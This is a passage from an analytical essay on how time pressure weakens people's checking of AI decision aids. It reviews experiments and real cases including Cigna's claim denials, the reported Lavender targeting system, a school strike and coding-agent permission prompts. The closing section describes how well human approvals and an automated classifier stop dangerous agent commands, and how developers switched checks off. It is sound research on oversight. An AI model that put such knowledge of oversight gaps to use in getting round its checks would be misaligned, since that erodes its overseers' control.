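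These results don't deserve much weight, partly because Haduong and Smith chose the reviews so that the AI system was correct on half of them. Participants working alone were correct about 52% of the time, so following the system more or less often could hardly change their accuracy. This makes the task very different from working with an aid that is right nine times in ten.

Each participant also saw only four pieces of wrong advice under each payment rule. The second measure counts only those where the participant's first answer was right, which would be about two per person. Individual scores must therefore be very noisy, although having about 100 people in each group helps.

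The paper's reported results also contradict each other. The text states that ChatGPT's explanations significantly improved accuracy, but the appendix reports the same accuracy after advice for all three explanation groups, 55% under the baseline rule and 52% in the timed condition. The statistical models also give only one coefficient for "explanation" and one for "pressure", even though each had three versions, so they can't show whether the deadline affected one kind of explanation more than another.

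The researchers report statistically significant effects of the deadline within the ChatGPT group, but no test of whether that group's losses were larger than those of the group without explanations. The claim that time pressure cancelled the explanations' benefit needs that comparison. The experiment gives a reason to suspect that fluent explanations become less useful under time pressure, and its design is worth repeating with a better aid and more mistakes per person.

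The financial penalty had a different effect from the time limit. Participants who could lose money spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. Higher pay did reduce overreliance in Vasconcelos's mazes, but people could find the right answer to those with effort. Hotel reviews give most people little useful evidence, so extra effort may not improve their answers.

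### Competing tasks

*The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 people did several tasks at once in a simulated drone control room. An AI system helped with one of the tasks by raising alerts, and participants could use a basic explanation of what it had perceived. The researchers set the workload to low, medium or high, and told participants to give the AI-assisted task either low or high priority.

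As workload rose, participants did worse on the assisted task and relied more on the AI system, especially when the task had low priority. They also verified fewer of its alerts, even though many were false. Task priority significantly affected how much they used the explanations, but workload did not.

Participants under a heavy workload seem to have kept using the explanations while checking less of the evidence. If explanations had prompted people to check the alerts, we might expect both to fall together. The result fits the distinction between paying attention to an explanation and verifying the alert. But with only 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall in the use of explanations.

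Alami and colleagues describe some of the extra reliance as proper offloading, because a busy operator has good reason to leave part of the work to a machine. Whether it was sensible to verify fewer alerts depends on the harm done by accepting false ones and the benefit of the time saved. Accepting a false alert may be worthwhile if the operator uses the ten seconds saved by not checking it to prevent a collision in another task. All six conditions included the AI system and its explanations, so the experiment shows how workload changes the use of explanations but not whether people would have done worse without them.

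### Comparisons nobody has made

Together with Rosbach's pathology experiment, these studies cover several parts of the problem:

| Experiment | What varied the time available | Did the explanation vary? | Comparison with people's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Ten-second countdown or none | No | First answers, two weeks earlier |
| Tatasciore and Loft | 12 or 25 seconds | Yes, more or less transparency | None reported |
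| Swaroop and colleagues | Visible timers or none | No | Separate group without AI |
| Haduong and Smith | 30-second limit for a bonus, or none | Yes, none and two kinds | First answers, before the advice |
| Alami and colleagues | Workload | No | None reported |

None of these experiments used the full ten-condition design that would separate the effects of the deadline, the advice and the explanation. Haduong and Smith came close, but their participants always answered before seeing the advice, so their design can't show what happens when a hurried person sees the advice and the explanation first, as with many decision aids.

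None of these experiments has tested an explanation at a series of deadlines, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds. Comparing two levels of time pressure can show that a deadline matters, but not how short it must be before an explanation stops being worth reading. The cost-benefit account predicts that a highlighted region should remain useful at shorter deadlines than a paragraph with the same content. Testing this would require comparing the two formats at several deadlines while keeping the content the same. Haduong and Smith's two kinds of explanation differed in content as well as format.

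These experiments did not record where people looked, and the eye-tracking studies had no deadline. So when an explanation doesn't help a hurried person, we can't tell whether they never read it, read it without checking the evidence, or checked the evidence and still accepted the advice.

Among these experiments, only Rosbach's had experts do a version of their own job under a deadline, and those experts never saw advice without an explanation. Professionals may know which part of an explanation to check, and after months of use they may need only a second or two to check it. Or they may instead have learned that the explanation is nearly always reassuring and stopped looking at it. A session of 20 or 30 minutes with new users can't show which habit they would form.

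## Interface designs for operators with little time

An organisation that can't give its operators more time can still change when they see the advice, how much of it they see and which cases they spend the most time on. But these changes often take time themselves. A design that reduces errors by making operators think for another 20 seconds won't help someone who has a 12-second deadline, and researchers tested many of these designs without a deadline.

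### Forming a view before seeing the advice

People who must answer before seeing advice have to examine the evidence, because they cannot just check whether the advice looks reasonable. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) treat this requirement as one of several *cognitive forcing functions*. The term comes from medicine, where it refers to measures that interrupt quick, intuitive decisions, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis.

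An experiment with 199 online participants tested three forcing designs. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI system suggested a replacement and explained it with figures for carbohydrates and flavour, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. In the first design, participants answered before seeing the advice. In the second, they had to click a button to see it, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it while the AI system supposedly processed the image.

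When the system picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw the advice and explanation at once accepted its choice 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. Participants with a forcing design accepted the wrong choice 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People working alone found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

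Over all the meals, participants found the right ingredient about as often with forcing designs (57%) as without them (56%). Forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the system was wrong, so the averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when it was right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs and report their results together, so we can't tell the effect of judging first alone.

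The paper also reports that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the average ratings show only mild dislike. On a five-point scale, participants rated the complexity of the forcing designs at 2.95 and that of the simpler designs at 2.64. They trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. Much of the evidence for a trade-off comes from correlations, in which people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. Those people may have checked less because they liked the system, which would not show that people dislike a design because it makes them check.

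Professionals may be harder to influence than online participants. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's answers from the start, while the other eight made a provisional diagnosis first. When the system flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. For findings that needed urgent care, the rates were only two points apart, at 67% and 65%. The radiologists may already have been taking more care where a mistake would be dangerous.

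Judging first did not clearly improve diagnosis. On the findings where the correct answer was least disputed, radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time when the system was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the system was right, those who judged first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. These differences are uncertain, but if they are real, judging first would lower overall accuracy by about 1.5 points with a system that is right in 92% of cases.

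The radiologists who judged first revised only 5% of the provisional diagnoses that conflicted with the system's, although the system was more accurate than they were. If operators behave like this at work, a judgement-first design may reduce overreliance mainly by leading them to ignore the advice.

Fogliato and colleagues expected judging first to take longer, but the two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image. This is weak evidence that the design adds no time, because individual speeds varied so much that the true difference could exceed a minute in either direction. The radiologists also had no deadline. In the timed alien puzzles, judging first added 14 seconds per patient.

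Trainee teachers at a Chinese university also resisted misleading advice better when they answered before seeing it. In an experiment published in 2026, they chose teaching plans and reasons for them, with recommendations from generative AI. When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who answered first had 1.9 times the odds of getting both the plan and the reason right. When it was good, they had 0.82 times the odds. The second difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval, from 0.60 to 1.13, does not rule out a sizeable reduction. Half of the recommendations were misleading, so scepticism helped more than it would with a system that is right nine times in ten.

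### Advice only after a disagreement

Operators who judge first could save time by seeing the advice only when it differs from their own answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 online participants, who compared pairs of faces with no time limit. The AI system judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In one condition, its verdict appeared with the faces. In another, participants answered first and saw the verdict only if it differed from their answer.

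The published percentages imply that participants needed a second look at about 15% of pairs. If each second look takes five seconds, this adds less than a second per pair on average. Participants were right 93.2% of the time with this design and 92.3% of the time when they saw the advice at once, a difference that was not significant.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that designs like this can reduce overreliance but lead people to reject more good advice. If we count every pair, the results of this experiment look quite different:

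| | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers when the AI system was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Wrong answers when the AI system was wrong | 28% | 38% |

The conclusion is based partly on how often people agreed with the advice they saw. But people in the second condition saw advice only when their own answer differed from it, so they were bound to agree less often. They also saw no advice when they and the system made the same mistake, which accounts for about 26 of the 38 percentage points. A passport officer using this design would probably take the absence of advice as confirmation. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because each participant saw only three wrong verdicts per condition.

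### More time for doubtful cases

Changing the order of work can weaken anchoring, and so can giving people more time to move away from the advice once they have seen it. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that people adjust too little from an anchor because adjusting takes time and effort. If so, stopping early may be a sensible compromise between speed and accuracy.

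In their first experiment, 47 online participants predicted whether students would pass a class. They saw an AI system's prediction from the start, without an explanation, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. They couldn't move on early. The researchers reversed eight of the system's correct predictions to create mistakes that participants had a good chance of noticing.

Participants rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time at every limit, so the extra time did not make them more likely to disagree in general. But the experiment had no group that worked without advice at each time limit, so part of the improvement may have come from people judging students better with more time, with or without advice. The estimated effect of time is also imprecise, with a 95% interval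 of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points for each extra second.

Giving operators longer on every case is inefficient when most advice is right. Suppose 8% of the advice is wrong and an extra 15 seconds exposes another 19% of the errors, as in this experiment. Catching each additional error then takes 15 ÷ (0.08 × 0.19) = 987 seconds, or more than 16 minutes. If the organisation adds the extra time only to cases where 25% of the advice is wrong, this falls to 316 seconds, a little over five minutes.

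Rastogi and colleagues tested this kind of allocation with 479 people. The AI system was fairly confident about 20 students and less confident about another 20. One group had 25 seconds for each low-confidence case and 10 seconds for each of the others. A second group had the same limits but also saw whether the system's confidence was low or high. Two comparison groups had the same average time, 17.5 seconds per case. One had that limit for every case, and the other had a random mixture of long and short limits. A final group had 25 seconds per case and no AI.

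| Group | Correct when the AI system was wrong and had low confidence | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Same limit for every case | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Random limits | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Longer for low-confidence cases | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| Longer for low-confidence cases, with confidence shown | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Longer time limits alone made almost no difference. People who also knew why they had more time did significantly better on the cases where the system was wrong and had low confidence, but not overall. No group saw the confidence label with equal time limits, so the label alone may have caused the improvement. Even the people who knew why they had more time scored 18 points lower on those cases than people who had the same 25 seconds and no AI.

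People who had the varied time limits without the label also agreed less often with the system's high-confidence predictions. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that spending the most time on the system's weakest cases led them to underrate it. An organisation that gives operators extra time for doubtful cases should therefore tell them which cases those are.

This approach also depends on the system having low confidence when it is wrong. When it was wrong with high confidence, people working alone were right only 29.8% of the time, so more time would probably have helped them less.

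### Why extra time can also increase agreement

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found what looks like the opposite effect. People answered estimation and spatial problems before seeing an AI suggestion, and they followed the suggestion more when they had longer to reconsider.

Both results make sense if extra time helps people move away from the answer they started with, which was the AI system's in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues and their own in the experiment by Cao and colleagues.

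As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 50% of people can reconsider a case in five seconds and 80% can in 15 seconds, and that 60% of those who reconsider change their answer. The longer limit then raises the share of people who abandon their starting answer from 30% to 48%. People who started with the AI system's answer therefore agree with it less often, while those who started with their own switch to the system's answer more often.

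Neither experiment varied the order of work, so this explanation is untested, but it suggests that designers should set the order and the time limit together. An operator who makes a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, and then has only two seconds to reconsider, may lose most of the benefit of good advice.

The two findings also differ in that Rastogi and colleagues report how often people rejected wrong advice, while Cao and colleagues report how often people followed the AI system's suggestions.

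### Showing less information

A shorter explanation takes less time to read, but it helps most if it also makes the advice easier to check, as when an evidence card directs an X-ray reader to one corner of the lung. A confidence display is even shorter and might be a single word, such as "unsure".

However, confidence displays have had little success in experiments. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore and colleagues found that showing the aid's confidence did not make people use its advice more accurately. In the meal experiment, participants who saw a percentage whenever the system was uncertain did no better than those who saw only the explanation. A confidence label did seem to help when Rastogi and colleagues combined it with a longer time limit. Perhaps a warning is more useful to people who have time to act on it. It doesn't show what is wrong or where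 to look, so they still have to do all of the checking.

Another option is to show operators advice or explanations only when they ask for them. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants could press a key to see the AI system's verdict on two faces, and did so for 27% of pairs. They were more likely to follow advice they had asked for than advice that appeared automatically. In a further experiment, the verdict was always visible and participants could ask for a similarity score. They asked for only 13% of pairs, and were less likely to follow the verdict when they did.

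People seem to have asked for the verdict when they were undecided and for the score when they were suspicious. Neither option changed their overall accuracy. Showing the score only on request may still be worthwhile because it saves time. If reading a score takes two seconds, an operator who asks for it in 13% of cases saves an average of about 1.7 seconds per case, minus the time spent deciding whether to ask. These experiments had no time limit, and a hurried operator might stop asking altogether.

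Tatasciore and colleagues found that, in the vehicle management task, people who chose how much of an aid's reasoning they saw did no better than people shown a fixed amount. This design depends on operators knowing when more information would help them, and Chan's loan experiment suggests that people can judge this badly.

Making advice very quick to take in can also encourage people to accept it. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) had 32 people select targets in a time-critical task. AI cues appeared either within the scene, through augmented reality, or on a flat map. The cues within the scene led to more overreliance, possibly because people using the map had to look back at the scene to find the target and did a little checking as they looked.

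A system can also flag a decision as important without recommending an answer. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes an experiment that compared such signals with direct instructions in a game. Instructions produced the larger immediate improvement, but players then made more mistakes on later moves without guidance. Signals led players to slow down, and improved both the current move and later ones. For a passport officer, the signal could be a light that means "look again". The officer would still have to compare the faces, because the system gives no verdict to accept. But each look takes time, so the light would need to come on rarely and for the right travellers.

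### Matching assistance to the operator

A design that slows everyone down wastes the time of people who already check the advice carefully. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the people who needed more protection from overreliance. They again used the alien puzzles with visible timers.

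Researchers planted wrong advice in some easy puzzles to find out who overrelied on the AI. In the first experiment, with 147 people, two of these probe questions were enough to classify participants as higher or lower overreliers with 92% accuracy. Response times and personality questionnaires did not usefully improve the classification. Two probes took about six minutes because ordinary puzzles came in between.

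In the second experiment, with 526 people, overreliers got no advice when the AI system was uncertain and saw advice first when it was certain. Other participants nearly always saw advice first, except on easy puzzles where the system was certain, when they judged first. The researchers compared this policy with three others, including one that always showed advice first. Scores are relative to the AI system's own average:

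| | Overreliers, score | Overreliers, seconds | Others, score | Others, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +0.03 | 32.5 | +0.05 | 50.6 |
| Always advice first | −0.03 | 31.0 | +0.09 | 43.5 |

Overreliers scored significantly higher with the personalised policy and were hardly any slower. The others gained nothing and took about seven seconds longer per patient. Personalising brought no significant improvement across the whole group. On these results, an organisation would do better to change the assistance only for overreliers and keep giving everyone else the advice first.

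Even the gain for overreliers may be hard to reproduce at work. The researchers assumed that the AI system was uncertain whenever its advice was wrong and certain whenever it was right or second-best, so overreliers under the personalised policy never saw wrong advice after the probes. Real systems sometimes give wrong advice with high confidence, and the policy would show that advice to overreliers, who are the most likely to accept it.

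People's habits also changed with the assistance they received. Among participants classified as lower overreliers, those who saw a random mixture of designs accepted 18% of the wrong advice in the second half of the session, while those with the personalised policy accepted 41%. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learned from the mixture to verify the advice. An operator who passes two probes could therefore still become an overrelier later the same day, so an organisation would have to keep testing operators.

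Probes are also risky outside the laboratory, because if an operator accepts a planted wrong answer, somebody has to cancel the decision before it affects a real patient or traveller. Swaroop and colleagues note that airport baggage screening already uses similar tests, so probes can be used in real work, but each one takes time from real cases.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) reduced overreliance by inserting forced pauses in response to users' trust in the AI system. An article from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes a system that learned when to give a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer. In experiments with 316 and 964 people choosing exercise for fictitious patients, participants made more accurate decisions with this system than with one that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. The article mentions no deadline. If operators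 had one, withholding the answer would leave some of them without enough time to work it out.

### Accountability for accuracy

An organisation can also give operators a stronger reason to check the AI's advice by holding them accountable, which requires no change to the screen. Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. People who expect to justify a decision risk more by accepting advice they haven't checked.

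The result may not carry over to professionals, since making airline pilots more accountable had no significant effect in the earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots may already feel accountable for a flight, in which case a researcher's request to justify their actions would add little. Accountability also doesn't give operators more time to check. If managers hold operators responsible for accuracy but also count the cases they complete, the operators may focus more on whichever measure affects their pay.

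### The designs compared

"Deadline" in this table includes visible timers that people could overrun.

| Design | Extra time per case | Tested under a deadline? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | 14 seconds in timed puzzles, unclear for radiologists | Yes, in puzzles and luggage screening | Often less acceptance of wrong advice, but people may also dismiss good advice |
| Waiting 30 seconds for the advice | Up to 30 seconds | No | Less overreliance when combined with two other designs, no separate estimate |
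| Advice only after disagreement | A second look at about 15% of cases | No | Similar overall accuracy, more mistakes when the AI system was wrong |
| 25 seconds for every case instead of 10 | 15 seconds | Yes, at four time limits | Rejection of wrong advice rose from 48% to 67% |
| More time for doubtful cases, with confidence shown | None on average | Yes | Better when the AI system was wrong and had low confidence, no overall gain |
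| Confidence display alone | Probably very little | Not as a comparison | No clear improvement |
| Similarity score on request | Only in the 13% of cases where people asked | No | No change in overall accuracy |
| Transparency chosen by the operator | Time to choose and read | Not as a comparison | No better than a fixed level |
| Assistance adapted to overreliance | About 2 seconds for overreliers, 7 for others | Yes, with visible timers | Higher scores for overreliers only |
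| Accountability for accuracy | Unknown | Not as a comparison | Less automation bias among students, no significant effect among pilots |

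## Review times in real workplaces

Holding operators accountable for accuracy achieves little if they have no time to check anything. Few organisations publish how much time their operators get, and the available figures are of different kinds. A newspaper's figure of "20 seconds per case" might be a manager's target, an average from company records or one officer's memory of a typical day. Organisations also rarely report how many of the aid's mistakes their operators catch, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the time was enough.

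### Passport control

Hua and colleagues cite reports that passport control has target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Actual times may be longer or shorter. The targets cover the whole encounter, in which an officer may have to handle the passport, ask questions and read the system's result as well as compare two faces. People take five or six seconds to compare two faces when they aren't hurried, so even the 40-second target leaves enough time for a proper comparison if the other tasks go smoothly.

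The target is harder to meet when the queue is longer or fewer desks are open. Suppose 180 passengers arrive together and the airport wants to clear them in half an hour. With four desks open, each passenger gets 40 seconds. Five desks allow 50 seconds each, and seven allow 70. Opening the fifth desk would therefore give officers enough time to look at every face again, which no change to the screen can do.

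More time doesn't guarantee that officers will catch impostors. Hua and colleagues describe research in which professional face examiners and novices were both less accurate with two seconds than with 30, but they also cite evidence that experienced staff can miss a large share of fraudulent passports. A border authority can't calculate its miss rate from its records, so it has to send testers with other people's documents, as CBP did.

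### Insurance claims denied in batches

American health insurers employ doctors, known as medical directors, to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The average comes from internal company documents, which are better evidence than someone's recollection, but ProPublica doesn't explain how Cigna timed the reviews.

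The doctors were using a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna had listed the diagnoses that justified each test or treatment. If a claim's diagnosis wasn't listed for the test or treatment, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director to sign. The system is rule-based and did not learn from data, and in its reply to a lawsuit Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". As ProPublica describes it, PxDx is still a decision aid, because it recommended denials and left a doctor to approve them.

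Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, so the average of 1.2 seconds per claim isn't the time a doctor spent looking at each one. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. At the average rate in the documents, 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken about 40 hours at that rate.

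Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, but the cost of a proper review seems to have mattered more. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it estimated it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, so reviewing each claim individually could have cost more than denying it saved.

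Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said manual reviews would mean hiring many more medical directors. If each review took five minutes, reviewing 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 70 doctors. Muney also said the system was designed to stop payments for unnecessary or even harmful care, and that everyone can gain when health care costs less.

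ProPublica doesn't report how many wrong denials the doctors noticed before signing, but they had little chance of noticing any. The reason for a denial was easy to understand, since the diagnosis didn't match the test, but a doctor can't tell from a mismatch whether the patient needed the test. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

One patient, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. His case shows that the system could wrongly deny a claim, but not how often it did. The number of successful appeals wouldn't show this either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

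Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment and so don't stop anyone from receiving care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. A former executive disputed the company's account of the system's purpose, saying Cigna had been paying all of these claims before.

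Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the terms of their insurance plans precisely enough. It also removed three plaintiffs from the rest of the case because Cigna had produced evidence that their insurance claims never went through PxDx, and they had produced none to the contrary. The others could still pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and broken California's unfair competition law.

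Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by using PxDx. The judge rejected this reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm. At this stage of a lawsuit, a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish that the reviews took 1.2 seconds.

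No trial has tested the figure yet. The two sides were still questioning witnesses when they filed *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August to ask for more time. They proposed March 2027 as the end of arguments about whether the case can represent other patients. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A second group of patients is suing Cigna in Connecticut over PxDx.

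### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known figure for a hurried human check comes from testimony. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza for *Lavender*, an investigation that the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. The officers said a system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as possible targets.

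One senior officer, identified only as B., said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day, but elsewhere in the same interview he said "just a few seconds". No log or document supports either number. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, noted that none of the sources was named and that *Fortune* could not verify what they had told Abraham.

According to these officers, the check for suspected junior militants was to confirm that the target was a man, because the militant groups have no women in their armed wings. Officers could do this by listening to the person's voice. They did not have to find out why the system had chosen the person or look at the raw intelligence.

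B. also said the system's most common mistake occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and the system marked the new user. Checking whether the target is male can't reveal this mistake, so giving the officer five minutes for the same check would have caught few additional errors. Adding an explanation that nobody had to read would also have caught few. The check first needed to include evidence about who was holding the phone.

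The officers said that the army had checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If it checked 400, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The check measured the system's error rate, but not how many of its errors officers caught. B. also said that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days without enough targets. Accuracy was probably worse among those people than in the sample.

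Superiors set the pace, and B. said they shouted at officers to produce more targets. Another source defended the quick checks, arguing that in war there is no time to investigate everyone and that a junior militant isn't worth the effort. But time was short partly because of how the army chose to assign staff and set priorities. Working eight hours a day, one person could check 37,000 names in 26 days at 20 seconds each, and 100 people could spend an hour on each name in about 46 days. The army might reasonably have needed those people elsewhere, but the task itself did not require a 20-second check.

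The Israeli army (IDF) rejects this account. It told the *Guardian* that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and harm to civilians.

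Part of this reply is compatible with the testimony, since the army describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. The army's denial that any system makes such predictions is harder to accept, because Abraham quotes a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants.

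The officers' dates are also hard to reconcile. Some said the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, while another said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, argues that the tools seem to have served speed more than accuracy, but cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems. The 20-second figure is therefore best treated as one officer's estimate of his own practice.

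### A thousand targets in a day

American forces used Maven, an intelligence platform made by Palantir, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a *Newsweek* article from November 2026, reports that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This figure is easy to misread. Dividing a day by 1,000 gives one target every 86 seconds.

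That is the rate for the whole force, and it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. If 50 people had each worked on one target at a time, they would have had an average of 72 minutes per target, and 500 people would have had 12 hours. Analysts may also have prepared many of the targets before the war began. *Newsweek*'s figure doesn't include what we would need to estimate the time per review, which is how many people reviewed targets, how many of them had to approve each one and when they started.

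One of the first day's strikes hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) puts the dead at more than 150, at least 123 of them children. The newsletter summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Its headline overstates the evidence, because the officials listed outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not published the review.

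A Chinese summary of the American reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), describes how the mistake went unnoticed. American intelligence had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

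If this account is right, those staff made an omission error, missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it, as Skitka's students did. An explanation of Maven's advice would probably not have helped, because the warning was in a different system. More time might have helped, but only if somebody had used it to look at a recent picture of the site. Staff cuts make that less likely, because the remaining staff have more targets to check and fewer colleagues to ask.

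Palantir's spokesperson said the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. That leaves open who was responsible for noticing old data, and the answer depends as much on how the military organised the work as on the software. None of these accounts includes how long anyone at Central Command spent reviewing the school as a target.

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that on 13 July members of Congress called for the findings to be published. The Jerusalem Post's undated article *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that an investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. According to *Newsweek*, the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November 2026.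 Until it does, accounts of the causes rest on what unnamed officials have told reporters.

### Permission requests from coding agents

AI coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code now create a queue of decisions for software developers. Claude Code writes programs and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, it stops before running many of these commands, shows them to the developer, and asks for permission. The developer has no deadline, but the agent can't continue without an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that a developer may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

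Users approve 97% of the requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because a developer who read every command and judged it perfectly would still approve 99% if 99% were harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the longer plans that Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them, but they can also reject a safe plan because they want the program to work differently.

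A better test is to plant a dangerous command and count how many people stop it. Anthropic paid an outside firm to run this test on 1,053 professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Partway through the session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of them.

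Anthropic's figures for the two checks can be combined to show how often they overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused six of those, or about 5%. Using both checks on every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, a small gain for interrupting a developer hundreds of times a day. People might do better as a second check if they saw only a few doubtful commands, but this experiment didn't test that.

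Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so some of the drop may reflect differences between the people or tasks that produced long sessions. Still, we would expect a drop if repeated harmless requests teach people to approve without looking.

Anthropic reports no times, so we don't know whether the testers who refused took longer than those who approved. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had less to lose than a developer at work. The company was also comparing its own product with the alternative it wanted to replace. It doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

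Many developers had already found ways to avoid the requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Developers could switch off the checks with one setting, an option passport officers don't have when the queue is long.

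In August 2026, Anthropic replaced case-by-case approval with *auto mode* as the default on most individual and team plans. In auto mode, a classifier lets safe commands run and blocks risky ones. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the developer goes back to approving commands by hand. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

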